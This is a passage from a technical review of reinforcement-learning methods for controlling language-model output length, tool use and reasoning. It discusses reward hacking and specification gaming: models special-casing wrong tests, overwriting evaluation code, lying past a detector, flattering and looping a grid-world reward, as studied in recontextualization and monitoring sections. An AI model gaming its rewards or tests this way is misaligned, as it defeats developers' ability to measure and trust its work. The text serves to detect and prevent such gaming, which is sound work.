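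The main risk at the start of training is too little signal. When *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) capped an untrained 4-billion-parameter model at 2,048 tokens, 93.3% of its outputs hit the cap, and its average accuracy fell from 62.4% to 31.9%. On competition problems, nearly every output was cut off. One remedy is to tighten the limit gradually, as ThinkPrune does over three stages.

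*DLER*, the NVIDIA recipe that made a 4,000-token limit work without losing accuracy, shows that a limit can also make outputs shorter than it requires. In runs that did not discard questions whose attempts all received the same reward, outputs settled at about 2,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues attribute this to easy questions, which came to dominate the batch. By the middle of training, the model answered about 40% of questions correctly in all 16 attempts. When the researchers replaced these questions with harder ones, the model used more of the 4,000 tokens.

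The limit makes training faster than a length penalty does, because generation stops at the limit. L1-Max and Laser, the penalties that Liu and colleagues compared it with, require full-length rollouts before scoring.

### Forcing the model to stop thinking

The developer can avoid most of the penalty by cutting off the model's reasoning and still letting it answer. In *Scalable Chain of Thoughts via Elastic Reasoning*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) gave a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model 1,000 tokens for thinking and another 1,000 for its solution. If the model was still thinking at the first limit, the software inserted the marker that ends the thinking section, and the model had to answer from its reasoning so far. The reward measured only task performance, so a model that was cut off could still earn it if it had made enough progress by then.

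Stopping a model's reasoning early may sacrifice little accuracy. *The Halt Vector* estimates that a 7-billion-parameter model's confidence in its answer levels off after a median of about 1,650 tokens, but the model keeps reasoning until about 3,700. Stopping at the best point on each problem would have raised accuracy from 66.4% to 82.3%, because further reasoning changed correct answers to wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones. Choosing that point requires knowing the correct answer, so no fixed limit could achieve this gain.

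Xu and colleagues compared their method with L1, which puts a length target in the prompt and rewards the model for meeting it. The target is an exact length in L1-Exact and a maximum in L1-Max.

| Method | Training steps | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | | 41.0% |
| Forced end to thinking | 200 | 35.0% |
| L1-Max | 820 | 27.1% |
| L1-Exact | 700 | 24.2% |

This comparison makes the forced ending look better than it is, because the 35.0% comes from a test with no thinking limit. On the easier MATH-500, where the outputs were similar in length, the method and L1-Max both scored 83.6%, averaging 1,619 and 1,796 tokens respectively. The fairer conclusion is that the forced ending matched a length reward with about a quarter of the training steps.

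Tight limits still reduced accuracy on hard tasks. A 14-billion-parameter coding model trained in the same way solved 37.3% of problems on the LiveCodeBench benchmark when limited to 1,000 thinking tokens, 47.0% with 4,000 and 58.4% with no limit.

The model could also comply with a forced ending in form only, by continuing to reason in the solution section, where the limit on thinking doesn't apply. The solution's own limit restricts this but can't prevent it, so a developer should check whether solutions get longer as thinking gets shorter.

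### Forcing the model to reconsider

The software can also insert text to prolong the reasoning. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *VL-Rethinker*, wanted models that answer questions about images to check their work, which ordinary reinforcement learning had not taught them to do. They rewarded only correct answers. For a fraction of the rollouts, they used this procedure:

1. The model writes a complete answer.
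2. The software adds a sentence prompting it to verify, correct or question that answer.
3. The model continues from there and gives a final answer.
4. If the final answer is correct, the researchers keep the whole text, up to two for each question, and train the model to imitate it alongside the usual reinforcement learning.

The 7-billion-parameter model improved on all five benchmarks in the comparison, though two of the gains were small:

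| Benchmark | Without forced rethinking | With forced rethinking |
|---|---|---|
| MathVision | 29.8 | 32.3 |
| MathVista | 72.4 | 74.9 |
| MathVerse | 53.2 | 54.2 |
| MMMU-Pro | 40.9 | 41.7 |
| EMMA | 29.5 | 29.7 |

Training helped more than inserting the sentence at test time. On MathVision, making the untrained version reconsider every answer raised its score by 2.5% in relative terms, while training raised it by 8.5%. Reconsidering every answer sometimes turned correct answers into wrong ones.

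Wang and colleagues did not test a bonus for reflection, so their results can't show that forcing the model to rethink is better than rewarding it for doing so. A bonus for phrases such as "let me check" would be easy to exploit, because the model could write the phrase without checking anything. The closest evidence comes from tool use, where Kim and colleagues' bonus led their model to call the tool in every output with little gain in accuracy.

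One weakness of the procedure is that step 4 checks whether the final answer is correct, not whether reconsidering helped. Suppose the first answer is right 60% of the time, and reconsidering fixes a tenth of the wrong answers and spoils none of the right ones. Out of 100 attempts, 64 end up correct, and in 60 of those the first answer was already right. The model would learn mostly from examples of approving its first answer. The benchmark gains suggest it learned more than this, but a developer could make the examples more useful by keeping only those in which the answer changed from wrong to right.

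Verma advises excluding text the model did not write, such as search results, from the training update, because training on it teaches the model to predict the tool's output as if it were the model's own choice. A forced marker is equivalent to a mask that allows only one token, so its rescaled probability is 1 and a correct masked update does not train the model to produce it. The imitation step in *VL-Rethinker* is an exception, because the researchers wanted the model to start reconsidering without a prompt.

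### What happens when the constraint is lifted

A correct masked update never changes the score of a forbidden token directly, as the zero for C in the first table shows. The model may therefore still want to use the token once the mask has gone. Huang and Ontañón tested this by removing the mask from their trained agents:

| Map | Score with mask | Score without mask | Invalid choices per game without mask |
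|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40.0 | 33.5 | 64 |
| 10×10 | 40.0 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16×16 | 40.0 | 17.3 | 165 |
| 24×24 | 40.0 | 17.4 | 150 |

The last column counts how often the agents chose a square with no valid unit, in games of at most 200 steps. On the two largest maps, most of their choices were invalid, but these agents still scored far higher than the ones trained with penalties.

Length limits have a more lasting effect. Liu and colleagues trained with a 4,000-token limit and tested with a 32,000-token limit, but their 7-billion-parameter model averaged only 3,230 tokens on AIME 2024, compared with 13,241 before training. With no limit on thinking, Xu and colleagues' maths model used 32% fewer tokens than the original on the same test. Their coding model used 37% fewer on LiveCodeBench and scored slightly higher. *VL-Rethinker* also continued to reconsider some answers without any inserted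 sentence, more often on some benchmarks than on others.

A mask makes violations impossible, so the model gets no feedback on them. With a length limit, by contrast, the model can still start an answer that is too long, and it loses reward when it does. Forced rethinking teaches the habit by imitation. If the product can run the same grammar as the training software, the developer can leave the mask on. Otherwise, the developer should test without it before release, and may need to train for a while with violations allowed and scored as failures.

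### Changing the instructions when the task reward is flawed

Masks, limits and inserted text can't correct a task reward that pays for the wrong thing. If a coding model can pass a faulty test with a faulty solution, it can do so in perfect format and under any token limit. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* proposes changing the prompts instead of the reward. For a coding model, one step of training might run like this:

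1. The developer adds an instruction that discourages gaming, such as to write a general solution and never tailor the code to the tests.
2. The model writes its outputs under that instruction.
3. The usual reward scores them, flaws included.
4. Before the update, the developer replaces the instruction with one that permits gaming, such as to do anything to pass the tests.
5. The algorithm trains the model as if it had written the outputs in response to the second prompt.

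The first instruction discourages gaming while the model writes, so the reward has fewer gamed outputs to reinforce. The second permits gaming, which changes what the model learns from the outputs it does produce. An honest solution becomes an example of behaving well even when the prompt permits gaming, and a gamed one becomes an example of following instructions. Inoculation prompting uses the permissive prompt but doesn't discourage gaming while the model writes.

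In the first experiment, users asked a chatbot for help and mentioned a crude measure of success, such as the use of certain keywords. The reward scored responses only on that measure. The researchers sampled 50 responses from GPT-4.1-mini for each request and trained it to imitate the best-scoring ones. Ordinary training increased gaming, but gaming fell below its starting level when the researchers switched to a training prompt that invited the model to overfit to the evaluation criteria. Over five training runs, this improvement depended on the contrast between the two prompts. Using the same prompt to generate the responses and to train on them increased gaming, whether the prompt was neutral, permissive or discouraging. An irrelevant training prompt did not help either. A general invitation to overfit worked better than a description of the specific trick, so a developer may not have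 to predict exactly how the model will game the measure.

The second experiment gave the same model programming problems with three visible tests, one of which was always wrong. The reward was the number of tests passed, so a solution that special-cased the wrong test scored higher than a correct one. Ordinary training made such solutions more common. Recontextualization worked best when the model wrote solutions under a prompt that discouraged gaming and was then trained on them under a prompt that encouraged it. The paper also reports that the method worked in a setting where the model could overwrite the function that evaluated its code.

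Another experiment rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model for both quality and flattery over three rounds of training. On prompts designed to invite flattery, recontextualization produced responses as good as those from ordinary training, with less flattery. But it had a cost on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions:

| Prompt for writing | Prompt for training | IFEval | AlpacaEval (general quality) |
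|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | | 60.1 | 23.3 |
| Neutral | Neutral | 57.6 | 31.8 |
| Against flattery | Neutral | 55.5 | 31.9 |
| Against flattery | In favour of flattery | 55.4 | 30.0 |
| Neutral | In favour of flattery | 55.5 | 29.3 |

All three versions of recontextualization scored about two points lower on IFEval than ordinary training. This is a plausible side effect of repeatedly training the model on outputs that don't do what the prompt asks. The researchers also found it harder to get the trained models to misbehave on request, which is usually welcome but can hinder testing.

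The researchers used GRPO in an experiment on lying. A detector that caught 70% of lies labelled a set of example responses. Lies it missed scored 2, honest responses 1 and lies it caught −1. The researchers trained a reward model on these scores, then used it to train Llama-3.1-8B for about 300 steps. Recontextualization led to less lying than ordinary training and a higher true reward, which counts every lie as zero. But they later found that their code often pushed the ratio GRPO uses to limit updates outside its permitted range, so many responses dropped out of training. Ordinary training with the same distortion did about as well as recontextualization, as did recontextualization with random prompts, so the result is weak evidence that the content of the prompts mattered. In the chat and coding experiments, the researchers trained the model to imitate selected outputs. This avoids the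 problem but provides less evidence about how the method works in GRPO.

With a detector that caught 95% of lies, recontextualization did slightly worse than ordinary training:

| Training | Responses with lies | Reward during training | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.4% | 1.97 | 1.90 |
| Recontextualization, with a training prompt to lie | 6.0% | 1.81 | 1.71 |

The difference in lying is within the margin of error, but the loss of reward is clearer. Both methods reduced lying from 11.2% before training. When the reward is already accurate, there is little gaming to prevent, and changing the prompts makes learning less efficient.

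The order of the prompts also matters. When the researchers encouraged misbehaviour while the model generated responses, then removed the encouragement for training, the model learned to game the reward even though every label was correct. A developer could make the same mistake by adding a hint that helps the model explore but also encourages shortcuts, then deleting it before the update.

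## Selecting outputs or training questions while leaving the task reward unchanged

A developer can also leave the reward formula unchanged and choose what the model trains on. One approach is to train on only some of the outputs for each question. Another is to change how often each kind of question appears.

### Training on the shortest outputs

Shrivastava and colleagues at Microsoft introduced Group Filtered Policy Optimization (GFPO) in August 2025. The model writes a larger group of outputs than usual, such as 16 or 24 instead of 8. The algorithm keeps either the shortest outputs or those with the highest token efficiency, which is the reward divided by the number of tokens. It then computes advantages among the outputs it kept and sets the advantages of the rest to zero.

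Take a group of eight in which the algorithm keeps four. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, which gives the same GRPO advantages as 1 and 0 but affects the ranking by token efficiency:

| Length in tokens | Answer | Advantage in GRPO | Keeping the four shortest | Keeping the four most token-efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | correct | +1.29 | +1.73 | +0.58 |
| 2,000 | wrong | −0.77 | −0.58 | 0 |
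| 2,800 | wrong | −0.77 | −0.58 | 0 |
| 3,600 | wrong | −0.77 | −0.58 | 0 |
| 5,000 | correct | +1.29 | 0 | +0.58 |
| 7,000 | correct | +1.29 | 0 | +0.58 |
| 9,000 | wrong | −0.77 | 0 | 0 |
| 12,000 | wrong | −0.77 | 0 | −1.73 |

GRPO reinforces the 7,000-token correct answer as strongly as the 1,500-token one. If the algorithm keeps only the four shortest answers, it reinforces only the 1,500-token answer, but it also stops suppressing the two longest wrong answers. Ranking by token efficiency keeps all three correct answers and the longest wrong one, whose 1-point loss spread over 12,000 tokens is the smallest loss per token. Training then suppresses that wrong answer most strongly.

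If the 1,500-token answer had been wrong, the four shortest answers would all score −1, every advantage would be zero, and the model would learn nothing from the group, even though it contains two correct answers. This can happen often on hard questions. If short answers are right 5% of the time and the algorithm keeps eight of them, all eight are wrong in about two-thirds of groups.

A brevity bonus does worse in that situation, because it reinforces short wrong answers. But if a question needs a long answer, keeping only the shortest outputs can prevent the model from ever learning to solve it.

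### Results on Phi-4-reasoning

Shrivastava and colleagues tested GFPO on Phi-4-reasoning, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, training it for 100 steps on maths problems. These are averages over five benchmarks in maths, science and coding. The last column gives the share of GRPO's length growth that each method prevented:

| Training | Accuracy | Average tokens | Growth prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
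| Before reinforcement learning | 69.2% | 9,500 | |
| GRPO, 8 outputs | 72.1% | 13,000 | 0% |
| 6 shortest of 8 | 72.7% | 12,900 | 4.8% |
| 8 shortest of 16 | 73.4% | 12,000 | 29.7% |
| 4 shortest of 16 | 72.0% | 11,500 | 44.2% |
| 4 shortest of 24 | 72.3% | 11,000 | 58.2% |
| 8 most token-efficient of 16 | 71.7% | 10,200 | 79.5% |
| 4 to 8 shortest of 16, depending on difficulty | 72.9% | 11,400 | 46.0% |

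On individual benchmarks, keeping the 4 shortest of 24 outputs prevented 46% to 71% of the growth in length, and selecting by token efficiency prevented 71% to 85%. The saving in total length was smaller, about 15% for the first method and 22% for the second.

The proportion of outputs kept mattered more than the number. Keeping 6 of 24 outputs prevented 47.1% of the growth, close to the 44.2% prevented by keeping 4 of 16. Returns diminished once the algorithm kept less than about a quarter of them.

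The method in the last row keeps more outputs for questions with a lower average reward: eight for the harder half, six for the next quarter and four for the easiest. It prevented more growth than keeping 6 of 16 for every question (36.2%), which uses about the same number of outputs. A hard length limit can also vary with difficulty. Liu and colleagues shortened outputs by a further 11% to 15% when they gave *DLER* a tighter limit on easy questions and a looser one on hard ones.

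Shrivastava and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between GFPO and GRPO on any benchmark. But on AIME 2025, all nine versions of GFPO scored between 68.5% and 70.8%, below GRPO's 72.4%. A gap of two or three points is hard to detect with 30 problems, so a small loss on hard maths is possible. All nine versions scored higher than GRPO on the science benchmark GPQA and the maths benchmark Omni-MATH.

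Sampling more outputs adds less training time than one would expect from the group sizes, partly because the model's outputs become shorter. In the 2026 conference version of the paper, Shrivastava and colleagues report 7% more training time and responses that arrive about 30% sooner.

The reward in these experiments went beyond the task itself. It included a length term, which had failed to control length growth under GRPO, and a penalty for repeated phrases, and it gave badly formatted outputs the lowest score. The results therefore show that selection can strengthen a reward that already favours brevity, but not whether selection works without such a reward.

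### Later comparisons of length-control methods

In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) tried GFPO on two models with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, keeping the 8 shortest of 16 outputs. Both models' outputs became longer than in the same training without selection, especially late in the run. GFPO seemed to shorten outputs at first, but only because the software averaged the lengths of just the kept outputs.

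Nohara and colleagues suggest that the model failed to shorten its outputs because the filter removed long wrong answers from training. The example above supports this. As with Skywork's filter that left cut-off answers out of the average, the kept and discarded outputs both have an average advantage of zero, so the filter does not itself make the update favour short answers over long ones. Training can favour shorter outputs only through differences among the kept ones, for instance if the shorter ones are more accurate or the reward has a length term.

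The Phi-4 reward included a length penalty, whereas Nohara and colleagues switched off the one in their training recipe. They also removed the penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. Shrivastava and colleagues write that keeping the shortest outputs relies on that penalty to make tokens beyond the longest kept output less likely. The models also differed in size, and no experiment separates these explanations. The conference version of the GFPO paper says the method works across model sizes and families, so the evidence conflicts.

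*QLPO* (2026), a later selection method, chooses from 16 outputs using a rule that takes length into account. Compared with GRPO trained on all 16, it made outputs 45.1% shorter on one small model and 53.7% shorter on another, with comparable accuracy. The larger group does not explain these reductions, because raising GRPO's group size from 8 to 16 made outputs longer on both models. That increase does account for part of the difference, however, and the reductions work out to about 35% and 49% when compared with GRPO using 8 outputs.

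The choice of lengths to keep also affects accuracy. *LSPO* (2025) selects by length to improve accuracy. In its experiments, leaving out the shortest responses slightly reduced performance, and training only on responses of intermediate length gave the worst results. Selecting by accuracy was promising but less effective than selecting by length.

Nohara and colleagues' main experiments give some support to putting length in the reward. One of the methods they tested, Adaptive Length Penalty, uses this reward:

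$$\text{correctness} - \beta \times \text{length} \times \max\left(\text{accuracy on the question},\; \tfrac{1}{G}\right)$$

The penalty is heaviest on questions that the model usually gets right. On AIME 2024, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with the best setting of β scored 24.7% with outputs of about 6,600 tokens, compared with 19.5% and more than 12,000 tokens without a penalty. Across most of the models and benchmarks tested, accuracy rose with average output length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the maths tests, two of the three models kept improving as outputs got longer.

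They explain the decline by comparing individual answers with the most common answer to each question. As outputs got longer, the most common answer was right on more questions, but individual answers differed from it more often. A developer who samples many answers and takes a vote may therefore want longer outputs than one who uses a single answer.

Another weakness of comparisons between published length-control methods is that a reduced token limit during training may itself shorten outputs, whatever the length reward. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) points out that many of these methods train with a limit of around 4,000 tokens on models that originally trained with 16,000 to 24,000. A reduced limit doesn't explain the Phi-4 results, because that training allowed about 31,000 tokens per output.

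### Choosing questions for tool use

A developer can select training questions instead of outputs. In *From Reward Engineering to Data-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Effective Agentic Visual Tool Use*, Cui, Long and colleagues (2026) used this approach to teach a 7-billion-parameter model when to call tools that read text in an image, convert a chart to a table, or find and enlarge an object. Their method, AOVO, rewards only correct final answers.

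The method starts with a test of whether a tool would change the result. The software takes the model's reasoning up to its first tool call, or up to its final answer if it made no call. From that point, the model writes four continuations without a tool's output and four with it, for each tool. The success rates put each question into one of five categories:

| Category | Rule | Example: successes without and with the tool |
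|---|---|---|
| Repairable | At least one tool raises success by 50 percentage points or more | 1 of 4, then 4 of 4 |
| Harmful | No tool does so, and the one the model chose lowers success by at least 50 points | 3 of 4, then 1 of 4 |
| Saturated | At least 3 of 4 succeed, with or without any tool | 4 of 4, then 4 of 4 |
| Hard | At most 1 of 4 succeeds, with or without any tool | 0 of 4, then 1 of 4 |
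| Reasoning-dominated | Everything else | 2 of 4, then 3 of 4 |

Four continuations are a small sample, so Cui and colleagues checked how often chance alone would produce a large difference. When neither set of continuations had tool output, 2.3% of cases counted as repairable or harmful, compared with 53% when one set had real tool output.

The categories matter because a correctness reward can reinforce a tool call that contributed nothing. On a reasoning-dominated question, the model may happen to call a tool in the outputs where its reasoning succeeds, and training then reinforces the call along with the reasoning. On a repairable question, success depends much more on the call itself.

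After a supervised stage that used the same categories, reinforcement learning began with 50% repairable questions, 25% harmful, 15% hard and 10% reasoning-dominated. The researchers left out saturated questions, which offer little to learn. Every 100 steps, the software gave each category a new priority:

$$s = c\,|E_{\text{made}}| + (1 - c)\,\max(E_{\text{missed}},\, 0)$$

Here *c* is the share of outputs that call a tool. $E_{\text{made}}$ is the change in accuracy that those calls caused, and $E_{\text{missed}}$ is the change that a call would have caused in the other outputs. The software estimates both effects by rerunning recent outputs from the same point. If the model had called a tool, the rerun removes it, and if the model had not, the rerun gives it the option to call one.

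Suppose the model calls a tool in 60% of outputs for one category, the calls raise accuracy by 30 points, and calls in the remaining outputs would have raised it by 20. The category's priority is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.26. Harmful calls also raise the priority, because the model can learn from them when not to call the tool. Hard questions get extra priority if a different tool would have worked.

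The software converts the priorities into shares and averages them with the previous shares. The mixture always contains at least 40% repairable questions, 20% harmful ones, 10% reasoning-dominated ones and 5% hard ones. The extra continuations increase the computation used to generate outputs by 3.5% to 3.8%.

Cui and colleagues compared this with plain GRPO on the same data:

| Training | Perception benchmarks | Visual maths benchmarks | Outputs with a tool call |
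|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised stage only | 76.2% | 41.0% | 57.6% |
| Plain GRPO | 78.8% | 42.8% | 31.0% |
| AOVO, starting mixture never updated | 80.6% | 44.5% | 39.4% |
| AOVO | 82.6% | 46.6% | 45.2% |

About half of the gain over plain GRPO came from sorting the questions and using a good fixed mixture, and the rest came from updating the mixture. The gain may be partly due to when training stopped. Plain GRPO's accuracy during training peaked at 66% around step 400 and had fallen to 52% by step 600, when the researchers ran the benchmarks. An earlier version of that model might have done better.

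Tool calls also became more useful after AOVO. On OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, access to tools lowered accuracy by 2.8 points after the supervised stage but raised it by 4.4 points after AOVO. Calls corrected wrong answers more often and spoiled right ones less often. On the maths benchmark MathVision, the tools made almost no difference.

The comparison with tool-call rewards is weaker. On the perception benchmarks, AOVO averaged 82.6%, while DeepEyes, a published model trained with a bonus for correct answers that used the tool, averaged 78.2%. But DeepEyes used different data and tools, and plain GRPO on AOVO's data already reached 78.8%. The controlled test by Ma and colleagues provides better evidence, since the tool bonus there increased both helpful and harmful calls.

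### The same reward with different questions

AOVO's own experiments show how much behaviour can change when the reward stays the same. Cui and colleagues removed one category from the starting mixture or multiplied its weight by four, then trained as before:

| Starting mixture | Outputs with a tool call | Effect of tools on OCRBench accuracy | Perception benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 45.2% | +4.4 points | 82.6% |
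| No repairable questions | 1.2% | not given | 76.6% |
| Four times the weight on repairable | 98.1% | −4.3 points | 81.2% |
| No harmful questions | 83.4% | −3.5 points | 80.2% |
| Four times the weight on harmful | 6.9% | not given | 77.3% |
| Four times the weight on reasoning-dominated | 72.8% | −3.1 points | 78.9% |

When the training mixture had too many repairable questions, the model called a tool almost every time, as Kim and colleagues' model did when it earned a bonus for calling. It almost stopped calling tools when the mixture had none. Later updates to the mixture did not reverse either behavior, because once every output in a group calls the tool, or none does, the algorithm can no longer compare calling with not calling. Halving or doubling a category's weight did much less damage, changing accuracy by at most 2 points.

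Ma and colleagues found a similar effect when they changed access to the tool during training. They trained one model with a correctness reward but without the tool. When they later gave it the tool, it made few harmful calls, mainly because it made few calls at all.

The mixture of training questions can affect which habits a model learns, because the model uses the same parameters for every question and what it learns on one carries over to others. If it could learn the best response to each question separately, the mixture would affect only how fast it learned. Suppose the model can't yet tell repairable questions from harmful ones, and calling a tool raises accuracy by 30 points on the first kind and lowers it by 20 on the second. Always calling the tool then earns more reward than never calling it if more than 40% of the questions are repairable, so the developer decides which habit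 earns more by setting the mixture.

### What an unchanged reward guarantees

When the task reward is either 0 or 1, the average reward of any set of outputs lies between 0 and 1, so a wrong answer never gets a positive advantage and a correct answer never gets a negative one. This holds whichever outputs or questions the developer selects. Adding a brevity bonus to the reward, by contrast, can reinforce a short wrong answer or suppress a long correct one.

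The guarantee doesn't cover how a discarded output compares with the others. Like any filter, GFPO treats a discarded output as if it had earned the average reward of the kept ones. Its implicit reward therefore depends on length, even when the reward formula contains only correctness.

That implicit reward can favour long answers. On hard questions, an answer long enough to be discarded does better than a short one that will probably be wrong, which is the same incentive that led Composer to make broken tool calls. Ranking outputs by length may strengthen this incentive more than a fixed limit would, because an output has to be longer than the rest of its group to be discarded, and that length rises as the group's outputs get longer. This could partly explain why outputs grew in Nohara and colleagues' runs, although they didn't test it.

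A developer can remove this incentive by ranking only the correct answers by length and keeping all the wrong ones. A long wrong answer then still gets a negative advantage. Ranking by token efficiency has a similar effect when wrong answers score below 0, which may be why it prevented the most growth. If wrong answers score 0, they all have the same token efficiency and this effect disappears.

### Gaming the selection metric

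A selection rule can be gamed even without training the model. In best-of-*n* sampling, a model writes *n* answers, another model scores them, and the software returns the one with the highest score. Some scores are too high by mistake, and picking the highest score tends to select those answers. Economists call the equivalent problem in auctions the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

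Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured this in *From Curiosity to Caution*, using a language model with 3 billion parameters and up to 512 answers per question. They compared a standard reward model with a version that subtracts a penalty for unusual answers. To measure how unusual an answer is, they trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers and used its prediction error. They also tried selecting by the penalty alone:

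| Selection score | School maths, best *n* | School maths, *n* = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best *n* | BigBench-Hard, *n* = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Reward model minus penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 22.9% | 22.1% |

On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, almost none of the selected answers were correct when the reward model was used to choose from 512 candidates. The language model did not change, so the whole decline in accuracy came from selection. Choosing the most typical answer without the reward model worked far better.

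In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that, under common mathematical conditions, true quality has at most one turning point as *n* grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. When it rises and then falls, they call the peak the hacking threshold. Their method for finding this threshold needs some examples for which both the selection score and the true quality are known.

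Larger groups of sampled outputs are more likely to contain rare exploits. If a model gives a one-word guess in 1% of its outputs, the chance of at least one guess is 8% in a group of 8, 21% in a group of 24, and almost 100% in a group of 512. A rule that selects the shortest answer would select the guess every time it appeared.

GFPO applies the task reward after selecting outputs, a protection that best-of-*n* lacks. If the kept set contains a wrong guess and a correct answer, training suppresses the guess. The protection fails if the kept outputs are all wrong guesses, which can happen when a model guesses in a quarter of its outputs and the algorithm keeps the shortest quarter. The model then learns nothing from that question. When developers instead train a model to imitate the selected outputs, selection determines everything the model learns. For this reason, ordinary training on the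 best-scoring of 50 responses increased gaming in the recontextualization experiments.

Scoring after selection also depends on a sound task reward. Suppose a coding model can overwrite its own tests. Of 16 outputs, 2 overwrite the tests and pass, 4 solve the problem and 10 fail. GRPO gives all six passing outputs an advantage of +1.29. Now suppose only the four shortest outputs are kept, and these are the two that overwrite the tests and two failures. The two that overwrite the tests get an advantage of +1, and the correct solutions are dropped from the update. Wu and Tang found that models started gaming sooner when fewer correct solutions could contribute to an update. Selecting for brevity can have the same effect wherever cheating takes fewer tokens than solving the problem.

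A developer can look for these problems before training by sampling a few hundred groups of outputs from the starting model and applying the selection rule so that it keeps a smaller share each time. For each share, the developer measures how accurate the kept outputs are under a trusted grader and counts the groups that have nothing left to learn from. If accuracy starts to fall as the share shrinks, the rule is selecting for something other than good answers, and larger groups would make that worse.

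## Checking whether a training run has been gamed

Total reward usually rises whether a model is learning the task or gaming a constraint. To tell which is happening, a developer needs a comparison run and a measure of task performance that the constraint doesn't affect. These checks work whether the constraint is a bonus, a filter, a sampling-time constraint or a selection rule.

### Before training

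The comparison run uses the task reward alone and keeps everything else the same, including the data, the number of steps and the token limit. The token limit has to match because a lower one can shorten outputs by itself.

The developer should also measure the starting model. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained models in small grid worlds that have a visible reward and a hidden score that measures what the designer wanted. In a boat race, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters learned to step back and forth over one arrow tile instead of completing laps. Their visible reward reached about 22, while their hidden score ended near 0 out of about 50. Before training, the same models did badly on both measures and showed no gap, so training produced it.

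A run with random rewards is a useful extra control. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, used one when they trained a model to reason in Greek. Reinforcement learning cut the share of answers without the requested final line from 24% to 2.5%, and random rewards did not produce a similar improvement.

One run of each kind isn't enough. In an earlier, supervised stage, Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained the same configuration three times and changed only the random seed. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. To detect a difference of Δ points between two methods with 90% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs roughly

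$$n = 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs of each, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. Here σ was 4.4 points, so a 6.3-point difference needs about 11 runs of each method and a 3.2-point difference about 40.

Reinforcement learning results can vary less than that between seeds. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained coding models with three seeds per setting and found standard deviations below 0.5 points at 32 billion parameters and about 0.7 to 1.0 at 7 billion. If the standard deviation is 1 point, about six runs of each method are enough to detect a 2-point difference.

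Small test sets add noise to a model's scores. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested finished models repeatedly on small maths benchmarks and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points in their scores. A developer can reduce this noise by using more problems and sampling several answers to each.

Gaming may also appear in only some runs, as it did in the LeetCode experiment. If it appears in a third of runs, a single run will show no gaming two times in three, and three runs will all show none 30% of the time.

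The held-out measure should cover what the constraint doesn't measure. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained five models with a reward that checked only constraints such as word counts. On average, the models met the constraints on 44.9% of test prompts after training, up from 27.0%, but a language model judge's rating of their responses fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. For the maths model, the held-out measure is accuracy on new problems under a trusted grader, split by difficulty. If users will read the explanations, the developer should rate those too.

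### During training

The developer should plot each part of the reward separately, as Liu and colleagues did for GDPO, and split the task reward by difficulty. If the run uses a filter, the developer should also plot the share of outputs it discards and the accuracy with discarded outputs counted as failures.

Another curve tracks outputs that score high but look degenerate. Goldstein and colleagues used samples of 200 outputs to follow their model's collapse into very short answers. A sample of that size has a 13% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs in 1% of outputs, so one clean sample is only weak evidence that the behaviour is absent.

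Each kind of gaming tends to leave its own pattern:

| What the model does | Pattern in the curves |
|---|---|
| Gives up accuracy for a bonus | The bonus nears its maximum while accuracy drops below the comparison run, first on hard questions |
| Writes almost nothing | Median length collapses while the constraint score rises |
| Pads its answers | Length and repetition rise together, mostly in wrong answers |
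| Calls a tool only for the bonus | Calls approach 100%, but the tool adds little accuracy |
| Avoids a risky action | The action becomes rare while reward holds steady, as with Composer's falling edit rate |
| Exploits a filter | The discarded share rises, and accuracy improves only among the outputs that remain |
| Exploits the task reward | The task reward climbs while the held-out measure stays flat or falls |

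Some of these patterns can have causes other than gaming. A model also makes fewer tool calls when it no longer needs the tool, so the developer has to check accuracy before concluding that the run was gamed. If every part of the reward falls at once, unstable training is a more likely cause than gaming.

Yoon and colleagues produced both the collapse and the padding in one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, by changing its reward:

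| Reward | Prompts with constraints met | Quality out of 10 | Length in tokens | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 22.2% | 3.98 | 485 | −1.50 |
| Constraint checks only | 41.4% | 2.16 | 152 | −5.91 |
| Constraint checks plus a likelihood bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 | 1,677 | −0.68 |

The last column measures the likelihood that the original model assigns to each token of the response when given the request without the constraints. It falls when responses ignore the request and rises when they become repetitive, so a large move in either direction is a warning. Many training setups already keep a frozen copy of the original model, so tracking this likelihood takes little extra compute. Yoon and colleagues also used it to fix the problem, by giving the bonus only when the response's likelihood was between those of the original model's answers with and without the constraints.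 Constraint satisfaction then rose to 28.8% and quality held at 4.01.

Response length can look normal while the content gets worse. In *TRACE* (2026), a model rewarded only for well-structured arguments shortened its reasoning to a single claim with minimal evidence. After the researchers added a length reward, the model wrote well-structured reasoning that was factually irrelevant, and only a reward for accuracy reduced the problem.

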